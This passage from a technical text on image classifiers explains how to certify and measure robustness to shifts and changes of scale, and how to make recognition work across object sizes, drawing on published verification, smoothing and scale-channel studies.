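The method's main risk is that the chosen crop may leave out the object. If a small object touches the left edge of a 224-pixel image, only one of the 85 horizontal crop positions includes all of it. The method could then give the same wrong answer at every shift and still pass a consistency test. Shifman and Weiss chose test images that keep the main object fully in view, so their results provide little evidence about small objects near the edge.

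The theorem also covers only whole-pixel shifts that leave every shared pixel value unchanged. Noise makes two frames from a real camera differ slightly, and the remainder step in the random score can turn a tiny difference into a large one. The Mexican hat score should be less sensitive to this noise. With DINOv2, it reached 82.4% accuracy and 98.8% worst-case robustness, almost the same as the random score.

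For cyclic shifts, the method can also consider crops that wrap around the edges. Every shifted copy of an image then contains the same set of crops, so the predicted label never changes, as with the guarantees built into a network's layers. This version reached 83.8% accuracy with DINOv2 and needed no training.

### Checking every possible image

The simplest proof for a given image is an exhaustive search. For whole-pixel shifts of up to s pixels in each direction, this means checking (2s + 1)² versions of the image, which is nine for s = 1 and 2,401 for s = 24. If the classifier gives them all the same label, no whole-pixel shift in that range can change it. The check uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works for any architecture.

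Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, extended this idea to changes that seem to have infinitely many settings. Their program, VeriVis, rounds each pixel's new position to the nearest whole number, so many settings produce the same image. For example, enlarging a row of four pixels at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 by a factor c, where 1 ≤ c < 1.5, moves the last pixel to 3c, which rounds to 3 until c reaches about 1.17 and then to 4. The third pixel moves to 2c, which rounds to 2 until c reaches 1.25 and then to 3. These factors produce only three different images, and testing one factor from each interval covers them all.

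The number of images to check grows in proportion to the number of pixels for shifts, and at most with the square of the number of pixels for scaling. Pei and colleagues applied the method to 15 vision systems, including commercial services whose inner workings they could not see, and to 12 kinds of change, including blur and brightness. On average, they could verify about 32% of the test images. Their definition of a safe classification can allow any of the original image's k most probable classes, not only the original label.

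This proof depends on rounding positions to whole pixels. Most software, and in effect any camera, blends the brightness of neighbouring pixels instead, so moving or resizing an object can produce far more distinct images than VeriVis would list.

### Bounding the output over continuous changes

A program can cover every position or size in a continuous range by calculating limits on each pixel's value and then on the network's scores. The crudest method gives each pixel an interval from its lowest to its highest possible value. But these intervals also allow combinations that no real shift produces, such as one pixel at its brightest while its neighbour is at its darkest. The proof fails if the network misclassifies any of these impossible images.

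Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, reduced this problem with a system called DeepG, which keeps track of how each pixel depends on the shift. Suppose a pixel has the value 0 at first, 0.2 after the image has shifted by one pixel and 1 after two, with straight lines in between. DeepG finds a lower limit in three steps:

1. It samples some shifts and fits the highest straight line that stays below the samples. With samples at t = 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, the values are 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 1, and the line is 0.5t − 0.15.
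2. It finds how far the line rises above the true value between samples. Here the line gives 0.35 at t = 1, where the true value is 0.2, so the largest violation is 0.15.
3. It lowers the line by that amount, to 0.5t − 0.30, which is below the true value everywhere.

The second step must not miss a violation, so DeepG calculates how fast the difference between the line and the pixel value can change, to bound how much it can grow between the points checked. It divides the range into smaller pieces until the remaining uncertainty is negligible.

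The same procedure gives an upper limit of 0.5t. For any given shift, the pixel's value now lies within a band 0.30 wide, less than a third of the interval from 0 to 1. A second program carries these limits through the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no shift in the range can cause an error.

On handwritten digits shifted by up to two pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 77.0% of the images and intervals certified none. On pictures of clothing resized by up to 20%, DeepG certified 70.8% and intervals certified 19.1%. An uncertified image may still be classified correctly under every allowed change. Trying 100 random shifts of each digit image found errors on only 1.0% of them, so about 22% were neither certified by DeepG nor shown to fail.

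Training had a large effect on how much DeepG could prove. It certified 12.0% of the digits for a network with standard training, 46.5% for one trained on shifted images, and 77.0% for one also trained against small pixel changes. Training against pixel changes helps because the program that carries the limits through the network handles the leftover uncertainty as if it were pixel noise. A developer whose model is already trained may therefore be unable to certify much, even if the model rarely fails in tests.

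The calculation was also slow, taking about 28 minutes per image for one larger network, ResNet-18, even though the attempted proof covered rotations of only two degrees either way. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier that was 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, fast enough to use during training. They were also the first to verify a network for autonomous driving against geometric changes.

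*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, the newest version of DeepG. Super-DeepG replaces the repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can apply to all pixels at once.

| Test | Correct without any change | Certified by DeepG | Certified by Super-DeepG | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, shifts up to 1 pixel | 99% | 98% | 98% | 461, now 1.3 |
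| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248, now 0.8 |

Part of the gain in speed comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. The CIFAR-10 range is also very narrow, since 1% of a 32-pixel image is about a third of a pixel. On TinyImageNet, whose images are larger and more varied, Super-DeepG certified 15.9% of images under scaling of up to 2%, for a network that was only 26.1% accurate to begin with. Cohen and colleagues want to verify a program that finds runways for landing aircraft, but their method does not yet cover object detection.

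### Smoothing over random changes

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with a smoothed version, which outputs the class with the highest average probability over many random changes to the image. This is test-time augmentation with a known distribution of changes, which makes a proof possible. Because the method doesn't trace limits through the network, it can handle larger networks.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, applied the idea to shifts, scaling and other changes. Suppose the random shifts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in each direction. Shifting the image first only moves the centre of that curve. If the movement is small compared with σ, the old and new curves overlap heavily, so the averages cannot change much. The label is certain to stay the same for any shift shorter than

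R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here p_A is a lower limit on the probability of the leading class, p_B is an upper limit on that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 30 pixels, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 30 × 2.33, or about 70 pixels.

The two limits come from random samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which Li and colleagues set at 0.1%. Sampling also caps the size of shift the method can certify. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 samples the same label, p_A is only guaranteed to be at least 0.99993, which gives R = 3.8σ, or 76 pixels at σ = 20. The method therefore certified no ImageNet images for shifts of 100 pixels at σ = 20, but it certified 50.0% at σ = 30 and 55.4% at σ = 40.

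Scaling needs an extra step because software has to estimate values between pixels. Shrinking an image and enlarging it again does not restore the original, so a change of scale does not simply move the centre of a distribution of scales. Li and colleagues instead add random noise to the pixels and test many scales within the range. At each tested scale, smoothing gives a distance R, measured in pixel values, within which the label cannot change. They also calculate M, the greatest distance between any scaled image in the range and the nearest tested image. If M is smaller than every R, the certificate covers all the scales between those tested.

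The table compares the smoothed classifiers with ordinary ones. The last two columns show accuracy under the stronger of the attacks that Li and colleagues tried.

| Dataset and range | Certified | Smoothed, under attack | Ordinary, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shifts up to 20 pixels | 80.8% | 86.0% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet, shifts up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 30% | 58.8% | 67.0% | 51.2% |
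| ImageNet, scaling up to 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

On ImageNet, the ordinary network was more accurate under scaling attacks than the smoothed network with the certificate. Smoothing lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74.4% to 50.8%, and the added stability did not make up for this loss. For shifts, smoothing lowered accuracy only from 74.4% to 72.6%. These networks had also been trained on randomly altered images, so the results do not show how smoothing would affect an unmodified model.

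The proof for shifts has a gap if pixels that leave the frame are lost. Li and colleagues fill the empty space with mirrored content and treat two successive shifts as equivalent to one combined shift. But moving the row 1 2 3 right by one place gives 1 1 2, and moving it back gives 1 2 2 instead of the original row. The equivalence holds for cyclic shifts, or if the software keeps the whole original image, but not if a camera has turned away and no longer records the missing part.

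Certification on ImageNet took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per image. For whole-pixel shifts, checking every shift is often better because it gives an exact result and can take fewer evaluations. There are about 31,400 shifts of up to 100 pixels in any direction, while smoothing used 100,000 samples.

### What a certificate leaves out

Each of these certificates covers one image. Pei and colleagues call this local safety, as opposed to global safety, which would cover every image the system could receive. A certified rate is therefore an estimate from a test set and has sampling error. For the shifted digits, Super-DeepG certified 98 of 100 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 93% to 99% for the rate on similar images. The rate could be much lower for images from a different camera.

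Published rates are also calculated over different sets of images. Balunović and colleagues left out images that the network misclassified before any change, while Li and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues counted them as failures. DeepG's rate of 54.4% for one combination of small changes on CIFAR-10 covers only the 73.2% of images that the network originally classified correctly, so it corresponds to about 40% of all images.

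A certificate covers only the image changes it models. A proof for shifts that fill the empty edge with black or mirrored pixels does not cover new scenery entering the frame, and a proof for scaling does not cover the haze or lost detail that comes with distance. Checking shifted crops of a wider image avoids the first problem.

A proof that the label stays the same can show that the answer is correct only if the correct label is known, as it is for a test set but not for a new image in use. A system with computing time to spare could run the nine-version check on each new image and refer any disagreement to a person. The check would miss errors that occur in all nine versions, such as a pedestrian labelled as a signpost each time.

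## Measuring and explaining failures at unfamiliar sizes

The certificates described above cover changes in size of at most 30%, but a person who walks from 10 m to 100 m away from a camera shrinks to a tenth of their original height in the image. For a range that wide, a builder has to measure how accuracy changes with size, usually with a size-response curve, which plots accuracy against the object's size in pixels in the network's input.

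To plot accuracy against object size, the builder resizes the same test objects in steps, runs the classifier at each size and marks the sizes that were common in training. A network unaffected by size would produce a horizontal line. Altstidl and colleagues ran this test on handwritten digits at every size from 17 to 64 pixels. Most of the networks they tested, including an ordinary CNN, lost accuracy outside the range of training sizes, generally more at smaller sizes than at larger ones.

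Comparing classes whose objects naturally differ in size cannot replace this test. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the average object in a class covers between 1.5% of the image (swimming trunks) and 85.6% (spider webs). The correlation between this average and accuracy on the class was only 0.14. But classes differ in many other ways that affect accuracy, so the weak correlation does not show that size has little effect on accuracy.

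### Three ways to shrink an object

Suppose an object is 112 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 image, and the builder of a classifier wants to know what happens when the camera captures the object at only 32 pixels wide. Three common tests address different versions of this question.

| Test | Object's width in the input | Detail recorded across it | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the whole image to 64 × 64 | 32 pixels | 32 pixels | The final feature maps shrink too |
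| Shrink the object on a 224 × 224 canvas | 32 pixels | 32 pixels | Background fills more of the image |
| Shrink the image to 64 × 64, then enlarge it to 224 × 224 | 112 pixels | 32 pixels | The image is blurry |

Shrinking the object on a fixed canvas most closely matches an object moving away from the camera. Shrinking the image and then enlarging it again matches a system that crops a distant object and enlarges it for the classifier. Shrinking the whole image matches a system that uses smaller inputs to save computing time.

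Shrinking the whole image also disrupts the network's last layers. In ResNet-50, a 224 × 224 input gives 7 × 7 final maps, and a 64 × 64 input gives 2 × 2 maps, so global average pooling combines four values instead of 49. Averages of so few values are more often extreme, and the final layer was not trained to handle them. Touvron and colleagues found that the share of averages equal to zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%.

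The background is the main complication when resizing objects on a fixed canvas. Fatima and colleagues cut out the box around each ImageNet object and filled the gap with artificial background. They then resized the box and pasted it onto either the filled image or a background from another image. The table shows accuracy with the object in the centre.

| Width of pasted box | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, random background | ViT-Base, own background | ViT-Base, random background |
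|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 65.9% | 46.6% | 71.3% | 46.4% |
| 84 pixels | 56.5% | 28.4% | 63.7% | 28.6% |
| 56 pixels | 38.6% | 8.7% | 44.8% | 7.2% |

Size mattered much more than position. With objects on their own backgrounds, halving the box from 112 to 56 pixels lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 27 points, while moving it to a corner lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Background mattered about as much as size. An object's own background can reveal its class even when the object is hard to see, and a random background can suggest a different class, so accuracy on either kind of background doesn't measure recognition of the object alone.

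The effect of background also varies by class. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, used an image-editing program to give photographs from 33 ImageNet classes new backgrounds. A CLIP model's accuracy fell by 24 points on average, but some classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points. It is therefore best to paste objects onto backgrounds from the intended camera.

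*LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) used the third test, reducing images and then enlarging them. EVA-02-CLIP-B/16, a vision transformer from the CLIP family, had an average accuracy over 15 datasets of 69.6% on the original images. Its accuracy fell to 65.2% when images were reduced to 64 × 64, 53.5% at 32 × 32 and 28.1% at 16 × 16. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.0% to 29.4% when Touvron and colleagues reduced the input to 64 × 64 without enlarging it. The models and datasets differ, but the contrast suggests that 64 × 64 images still contain much of the detail needed for classification.

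### Lost detail or unfamiliar size

A network can fail on a small object because the image lacks the detail that distinguishes the object's class, or because the detail is there at a size the filters did not learn. More training on small objects can fix only the second problem. Capturing the missing detail requires a better camera, a longer lens or a shorter distance to the object.

Training the same network at several sizes helps to separate the two causes. Touvron and colleagues did this with ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

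| Input width in training | Tested at 64 | Tested at 128 | Tested at 224 | Tested at 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.2% | 68.2% | 55.3% | 13.0% |
| 128 | 48.3% | 73.3% | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| 224 | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 76.6% |

Write A(a, b) for the accuracy of a network trained at width a and tested at width b. The loss that a network trained at 224 suffers at 64 is then the sum of two parts:

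A(224, 224) − A(224, 64) = [A(224, 224) − A(64, 64)] + [A(64, 64) − A(224, 64)].

The first bracket is the loss that remains after the network trains at the small size, and the second is the loss that this training recovers. In the table, the total loss is 47.6 points, of which training recovers 33.8 and 13.8 remain. Unfamiliar size therefore accounts for at least 70% of the loss. At a width of 128, the total loss is only 11.6 points, of which training recovers 7.9. *Scale Calibrated Training* (2019) gives almost the same matched accuracies, 63.4% at a width of 64 and 77.1% at 224.

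The top row of the table is even clearer evidence that unfamiliar size alone can cause failures. The network trained at 64 falls to 13.0% at 448, although the larger images contain all the detail of the smaller ones and more.

Adjusting only the last layers recovers part of the lost accuracy. When Touvron and colleagues took the network trained at 224 pixels and retrained its final classifier and last batch normalisation step on images 64 pixels wide, accuracy at that width rose from 29.4% to 41.7%. This gain is about a third of what full training at 64 pixels recovers, so most of the problem probably comes from earlier filters.

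The remaining 13.8 points are an upper estimate of the accuracy lost to missing detail, because better training might extract more from the same small images. *Fine-to-coarse Knowledge Transfer For Low-Res Image Classification* (2016) gives an example with car models. A network trained on sharp images recognised 80% of sharp test images but only 1.7% of low-resolution ones. Training on low-resolution images raised accuracy on the low-resolution test images to 50.4%, and training first on sharp images and then on low-resolution ones raised it to 59.5%. The test images were the same in both cases, so missing detail could not have caused the errors that the extra training on sharp images removed.

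*An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection* (Singh and Davis, 2017) found that training on small images improved ResNet-101's accuracy on them. The study compared three versions of the network on ImageNet images reduced to between 48 and 128 pixels. An ordinary network that received the images enlarged to 224 pixels did worst. A network designed for small images and trained on them did better, and the ordinary network did best after further training on enlarged small images.

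This result also affects how to interpret the third test. Further training improved accuracy on enlarged images without restoring any detail, so part of the ordinary network's drop in accuracy came from unfamiliar blur. A builder using this test should therefore fine-tune a copy of the network on enlarged images before concluding that the detail is gone.

### Networks trained at one size

In *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales*, Jansson and Lindeberg (2020) measured how well a network trained on objects of one size recognises them at other sizes. They resized handwritten digits to between half and eight times their original size on a 112 × 112 canvas. They trained a CNN with eight convolutional layers on digits at 1, 2 or 4 times the original size and tested it on all sizes. The network did well at the size it had trained on, but accuracy dropped sharply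 once the size differed by more than a factor of about 1.4, which is roughly how much a pedestrian's apparent size changes between 10 m and 14 m away.

Digits larger than size 4 may not fit on the canvas, so failures there are partly due to missing content. Between sizes 1 and 4, however, lost detail cannot explain the drop, because networks that process several resized copies of each image (covered in the next section) performed well across this range. Their results differed by less than 0.2 points depending on which of the three sizes they had trained on.

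Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, tested whether a CNN trained on varied sizes could learn a general rule. Training on digits between sizes 1 and 2, or between sizes 2 and 4, made the network reliable within the training range but no better outside it. Learning to give a digit the same label at sizes 1 and 2 did not help the network recognise it at size 4. In contrast, Gunasekar found that the benefit of training on shifted images can extend to larger shifts. This is because convolution applies the same filters at every position, but at only one size.

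### How random crops change object size

The random crops used in ImageNet training make objects look larger in training than in testing, because a crop contains only part of the photograph but fills the whole input.

Take a square photograph W pixels wide that contains an object r pixels wide. In training, the software cuts out a square of width σW, where σ is between 0.28 and 1, and resizes it to 224 pixels. In standard testing, it resizes the whole photograph to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224. The object's width in the input is

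training: 224r / (σW)

testing: 256r / W.

The testing width is therefore 256σ/224, or 1.14σ, times the training width. The software picks the crop's share of the photograph's area uniformly, which makes the average value of σ

(2/3) × (1 − 0.28³) / (1 − 0.28²) = 0.71,

and the average ratio about 0.8. For an object 100 pixels wide in a 500-pixel photograph, the widths are as follows.

| Stage | Part of the photograph's width used | Object's width in the input |
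|---|---|---|
| Training, smallest crop | 28% | 160 pixels |
| Training, average σ | 71% | 63 pixels |
| Training, largest crop | 100% | 45 pixels |
| Testing | 88% | 51 pixels |

If this mismatch lowers accuracy, enlarging the test images by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25 should help. For a network trained at 224 pixels, that means an input of 280 pixels. Touvron and colleagues found the highest accuracy at 288, the size closest to 280 that they tested.

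| Test input width | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.4% | 78.3% | 77.7% | 76.6% |

Larger inputs also contain more detail, which could explain the gain without any mismatch. To test this, Touvron and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with crops of a fixed size. Its accuracy rose only from 74.6% at a test size of 224 pixels to 75.2% at 256, then fell to 71.7% at 384. They conclude that the benefit of larger test images comes mainly from random resizing in training.

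The same comparison shows that random resizing still helps. A network trained on 64-pixel inputs scored 55.3% at 224 pixels if its training crops varied in size, but only 21.7% if they did not. Random resizing exposes the network to a wider range of sizes, even though the centre of that range doesn't match the test images.

The best test size depends on the network and its training settings. In *Learning to Learn Parameterized Classification Networks for Scalable Input Images* (2020), a ResNet-18 trained at 224 was most accurate at 320, reaching 72.4% compared with 71.0% at 224. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) notes that not all projects use the crop settings above, but that some mismatch is typical. A builder can calculate this mismatch from the preprocessing code before testing.

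### Changes of a single pixel

Very small changes in size can also change the label. Azulay and Weiss repeated their black-canvas test with pictures about 100 pixels wide, but enlarged each picture by one pixel instead of moving it. People could not see the difference, but the newer networks' labels changed about 30% of the time. As with shifts, the figure fell to about 10% for pictures about 220 pixels wide.

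When enlarging a picture by one pixel changes its label, a likely cause is the same aliasing that makes networks sensitive to shifts. If the top-left corner stays in place, the enlargement moves the picture's centre by half a pixel and its far edge by a whole pixel, so each part of an object shifts by a slightly different amount. Unfamiliar size alone cannot explain the change in label, because a picture 101 pixels wide is hardly less familiar than one 100 pixels wide, but it does make the network more sensitive to these small movements.

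Size-response curves can be jagged when the steps are small. When Touvron and colleagues increased ResNet-50's input width one pixel at a time, accuracy dipped just after multiples of 32, where the size of the final feature map changes. Averaging over several neighbouring sizes keeps a dip at one size from distorting the curve. It is also useful to record how often the label changes between neighbouring sizes, since an average can hide these changes.

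### Accuracy and tolerance of smaller images

Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, a study from September 2026, reduced each size-response curve to one number and compared 20 ImageNet classifiers from seven families. If A(s) is a model's accuracy on images reduced to a fraction s of their usual size, its characteristic scale is the smallest s for which

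A(s) / A(1) ≥ τ,

where τ is a fixed share of the original accuracy. A lower characteristic scale means that the model tolerates smaller images.

More accurate models had lower characteristic scales, with a correlation of −0.89 and a 95% interval from −0.96 to −0.78. The best-fitting line was

S = 1.639 − 1.282A,

where A is the original accuracy as a fraction. This gives 0.74 for a model with 70% accuracy and 0.61 for one with 80%. With a 224-pixel input, the two models would reach their limits at about 166 and 137 pixels.

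The number of weights alone explained 37% of the variation in characteristic scale, but it added almost nothing once accuracy was accounted for. Adding model family as a predictor raised the explained share from 79% to 86%, but with so few models, this increase could easily be due to chance. Some families had only one member, so the study could have missed a real difference between families.

The correlation does not show that raising a model's accuracy will make it more tolerant. More accurate models often also use newer training methods, including stronger augmentation, which could improve both accuracy and tolerance. A builder should therefore measure the chosen model's curve instead of calculating its limit from the line.

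The paper also does not state the value of τ, which can greatly change the result. In Touvron and colleagues' figures for ResNet-50, accuracy falls to 90% of its original value at roughly 0.7 of the usual width, and to half at roughly 0.36. The paper does not specify how the images were resized either, so it is unclear which of the three tests its results describe.

Kirupakaran also misinterprets the results for individual models, which are compared by subtracting the characteristic scale predicted by the line from the observed one. A positive difference means that a model needs larger images than predicted and is less tolerant than expected, but Kirupakaran calls such models more tolerant. Relative to their accuracy, Swin-T, a vision transformer with a difference of +0.057, is the least tolerant model, and MobileNetV2, a small CNN with a difference of −0.055, is the most tolerant.

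Dividing by the original accuracy can mislead when a model is barely better than chance. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a model that identified 2.7% of aircraft at full resolution and 1% at 16 × 16, which is the chance rate for 100 classes. It kept 37% of its accuracy, one of the highest shares in the comparison, although it was only guessing. They multiply the share by

1 − exp(−200E²),

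where E is the gap between full-resolution accuracy and chance. Here E is 0.017, so the score falls from 37% to about 2%. For a model 50 points above chance, the score barely changes.

### Comparisons with transformers and people

Pathak and colleagues tested 66 models on images with reduced detail. CLIP models based on ResNets lost the most accuracy, and the transformers generally lost less. Larger models also tended to be more robust. This does not contradict Kirupakaran's finding, because Pathak and colleagues did not adjust for original accuracy, and model size also predicted tolerance in Kirupakaran's data before that adjustment.

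Their test kept objects at their usual size in the input, so it does not show that transformers cope better with small objects. In the pasted-object test, ViT-Base was five to seven points more accurate than ResNet-50 when objects appeared on their own backgrounds, but no more accurate when the backgrounds were random. ViT-Base had also trained on image-caption pairs before ImageNet, so even its advantage on the objects' own backgrounds may not come from the architecture.

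People need much less experience of different sizes than convolutional classifiers do. Jansson and Lindeberg note that a person can recognise an object at a range of sizes after seeing it once, and they cite evidence of size-invariant processing in the primate visual cortex. They did not test people on the resized digits, so their experiments do not show how large this difference is.

To check whether reduced images still contain enough detail to identify the objects, a builder can show people the same images that the network receives, with the same list of possible labels. If people identify the objects at a size where the network fails, the necessary detail is still there. If people fail too, the detail may be gone, although a network trained on small images can sometimes use cues that people miss.

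## Making recognition work across sizes

If a small object still shows enough detail to identify it, developers can often reduce the classifier's errors without changing the camera. Resizing the input is the quickest remedy. The most demanding option is a network that applies the same filters at many sizes, which takes several times as much computation.

### Choosing the test resolution

A CNN that ends in global average pooling accepts images of different sizes, so a builder can resize the whole input to bring objects closer to a familiar size. The first scaling factor to try is the typical object size in training divided by the typical size in use, both in pixels of the network's input. For example, if objects were typically 63 pixels wide in training and are 45 pixels wide in use, the factor is 1.4. An input of 224 pixels should then be enlarged to about 314 pixels, or 320 if rounded to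 a multiple of 32. At 320 pixels, the network processes (320/224)² = 2.04 times as many pixels. If objects in use are too large, a smaller input corrects their size and also saves computation.

A larger input helps most when the camera records more detail than the network receives. The person 100 m away in the street scene was 17 pixels tall in the camera's image, but 8 after preprocessing shrank the image to 224 rows. Feeding the network all 480 rows would keep the person 17 pixels tall, but would require 4.6 times the computation.

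Changing the input size also changes the values that reach the last layer, so a short round of further training often helps. Touvron and colleagues retrain only the final classifier and the last batch normalisation step at the new size. They used 60 passes through ImageNet, after 120 passes of ordinary training, but each of the 60 needs less memory because most of the network stays fixed. In a 2020 follow-up, they note that developers can also retrain a few of the top layers. The method works with any CNN classifier, even if nobody can reproduce its original training.

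Images used for fine-tuning should be cropped and resized in the same way as those the classifier will receive in use, or the size mismatch will return. Fine-tuning only the last layers leaves the earlier filters unchanged, so it recovers only part of the lost accuracy. Using a single resolution also scales all objects by the same factor, so it does little for a camera that records people both 10 m and 100 m away.

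### Random resizing in training

Randomly resizing training images shows the network each object at many sizes and adds no computation when the network is deployed. The random crops in standard ImageNet training already vary object sizes, but they never make an object smaller than it is in the full image. To prepare a network for distant objects, developers also have to shrink images and fill the space around them, preferably with background from the camera the network will be used with.

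The range of resize factors is the range of sizes expected in use, divided by the size in the training pictures. If people are 79 pixels tall in the training pictures and between 8 and 79 pixels tall in use, the factors run from 0.1 to 1. The distribution within that range matters too:

| How the builder draws the factor | Share of training images with people 8 to 16 pixels tall |
|---|---|
| Evenly between 0.1 and 1 | 11% |
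| Evenly on a logarithmic scale | 30% |
| To match people spread evenly between 10 m and 100 m | 56% |

Sampling training sizes uniformly gives few examples of people who appear very small in the image, and they are usually the hardest to recognise. Sampling uniformly on a logarithmic scale gives each doubling of size the same share of examples, and is a reasonable default when the mix of sizes in deployment is unknown.

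The range of training sizes should extend somewhat beyond the expected sizes, because the ordinary CNN in Jansson and Lindeberg's digit tests was reliable only at sizes within its training range. Extending the range by a factor of 1.4 at each end is a sensible start, although training on people too small to recognize is of little use.

*Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* reports that training one network at several input resolutions raised accuracy at high resolutions and lowered it at the lowest one. Both effects weakened when the researchers reduced the difference in object size between training and testing.

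### Image pyramids

An image pyramid is a set of resized copies of one image. The same network runs on every copy, and the system combines the results, for example by taking each class's highest score. An object that is too large in one copy appears in another at a size common in the training images.

Suppose object sizes vary eightfold and each copy of the image is √2 (about 1.41) times as wide as the next. Seven copies cover the range, because the six steps between them multiply to (√2)⁶ = 8. In the copy where an object is closest to the familiar size, it differs from that size by a factor of at most 1.19. If the copies were a factor of 2 apart, four would be enough, but the difference could reach 1.41, about where Jansson and Lindeberg's ordinary CNN began to fail.

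The amount of computation depends on whether the system shrinks or enlarges the image. A convolutional layer's computation is roughly proportional to the number of pixels, which doubles with each step up in size.

| Object sizes in use, relative to training | Widths of the seven copies, relative to the original | Pixels to process, relative to one image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 times | 1 down to 1/8 | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/64 = 1.98 |
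| 0.35 to 2.8 times | 2.8 down to 0.35 | 8 + 4 + … + 1/8 = 15.9 |
| 1/8 to 1 times | 8 down to 1 | 64 + 32 + … + 1 = 127 |

Training a network on small objects and shrinking the large ones therefore takes much less computation than training it on large objects and enlarging the small ones. But shrinking discards detail that might have helped with the large objects. If the system processes a window of the same size from every copy of the image, rather than the whole copy, the total computation is seven times that for one window.

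Jansson and Lindeberg tested a pyramid in which the network examined every position in every resized copy of the image and kept the highest score. After training on digits of a single size, it averaged 97.6% accuracy between sizes 1 and 4, compared with 61.7% for the ordinary CNN. Between sizes 4 and 8, it averaged 73.7%. They attribute the errors to windows that show only part of a digit. In an enlarged copy of a large 8, for example, a window might contain only one loop, which looks like a 0. They also found that pretrained weights gave considerably worse results over wide size ranges than training the whole system from scratch, so adding a pyramid to an existing classifier may help less than it did in these tests.

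### Scale-channel networks

Jansson and Lindeberg's own design avoids most partial views by processing only a central window of fixed size in each resized copy of the image. Each copy and the network that processes it form a scale channel, and all channels share the same weights. The window covers a small area in fine detail in an enlarged copy and a large area coarsely in a reduced one. The design suits a single object near the centre of the image.

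Write S_s f for the image f enlarged by a factor s, and φ for the shared network. The output of channel s is

φ_s(f) = φ(S_s f).

If the object becomes t times as large, the channel's output is

φ_s(S_t f) = φ(S_s S_t f) = φ(S_st f) = φ_st(f).

Channel s now gives the output that channel st gave before, so resizing the image moves the outputs from one channel to another without changing them. Jansson and Lindeberg call this covariance, their word for equivariance. The network then takes the maximum over all channels:

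Λ(f) = max_s φ_s(f).

After resizing, this becomes

Λ(S_t f) = max_s φ_st(f) = Λ(f),

because multiplying every factor in a complete, endless set by t gives the same set. The network is therefore invariant to size, and the same argument works for an average over channels. If the factors are powers of √2, the equality is exact only when t is also a power of √2.

A real network has a limited number of channels, which causes errors at the ends of the range. The table shows invented scores for one class from seven channels, with factors from 1/4 to 2.

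| Object | Scores, from channel 1/4 to channel 2 | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 1 3 5 3 1 | 5 | 1.86 |
| Twice as large | 1 3 5 3 1 0 0 | 5 | 1.86 |
| Four times as large | 5 3 1 0 0 0 0 | 5 | 1.29 |
| Eight times as large | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 0.14 |

The average starts to fall as soon as part of the response leaves the range, while the maximum stays the same until the peak leaves. Jansson and Lindeberg recommend including a few channels beyond the expected sizes. Adding one at each end would bring the eightfold example to nine channels.

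End effects can be worse in networks whose layers combine neighbouring channels. *Deep Scale-spaces* (2019) found that equivariance errors rose sharply wherever a value's receptive field reached past the last channel. *Scaling-Translation-Equivariant Networks with Decomposed Convolutional Filters* (2019) found that the same kind of error, which the paper calls leakage, grew with the number of layers.

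How a network combines its channels matters as much as the channels themselves. Jansson and Lindeberg compared taking the maximum or the average of the channels' outputs with feeding all the outputs into a fully connected layer. They trained each network either on one size (1, 2 or 4) or on all sizes from 1 to 4.

| Network | One training size, tested at 1–4 | Training sizes 1–4, tested at 1/2–1 | Same, tested at 1–4 | Same, tested at 4–8 |
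|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 61.7% | 88.2% | 99.1% | 74.0% |
| Channels, fully connected layer | 59.0% | 89.7% | 99.3% | 89.5% |
| Pyramid, all positions, maximum | 97.6% | 97.1% | 98.8% | 79.4% |
| Channels, maximum | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 94.4% |
| Channels, average | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 96.5% |

With one training size, the fully connected layer did no better than the ordinary CNN, and adding channels made it worse. Training gave it no useful information about how to weight the channels that respond to other sizes, so those weights could take almost any value.

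Reducing the spacing between channels from a factor of 2 to 1.41 considerably improved the networks that take a maximum or average, but reducing it further to 1.19 made little difference. For a sixteenfold range, these spacings require 5, 9 and 17 channels respectively, so 1.41 is usually the best compromise.

### Gaussian derivative networks

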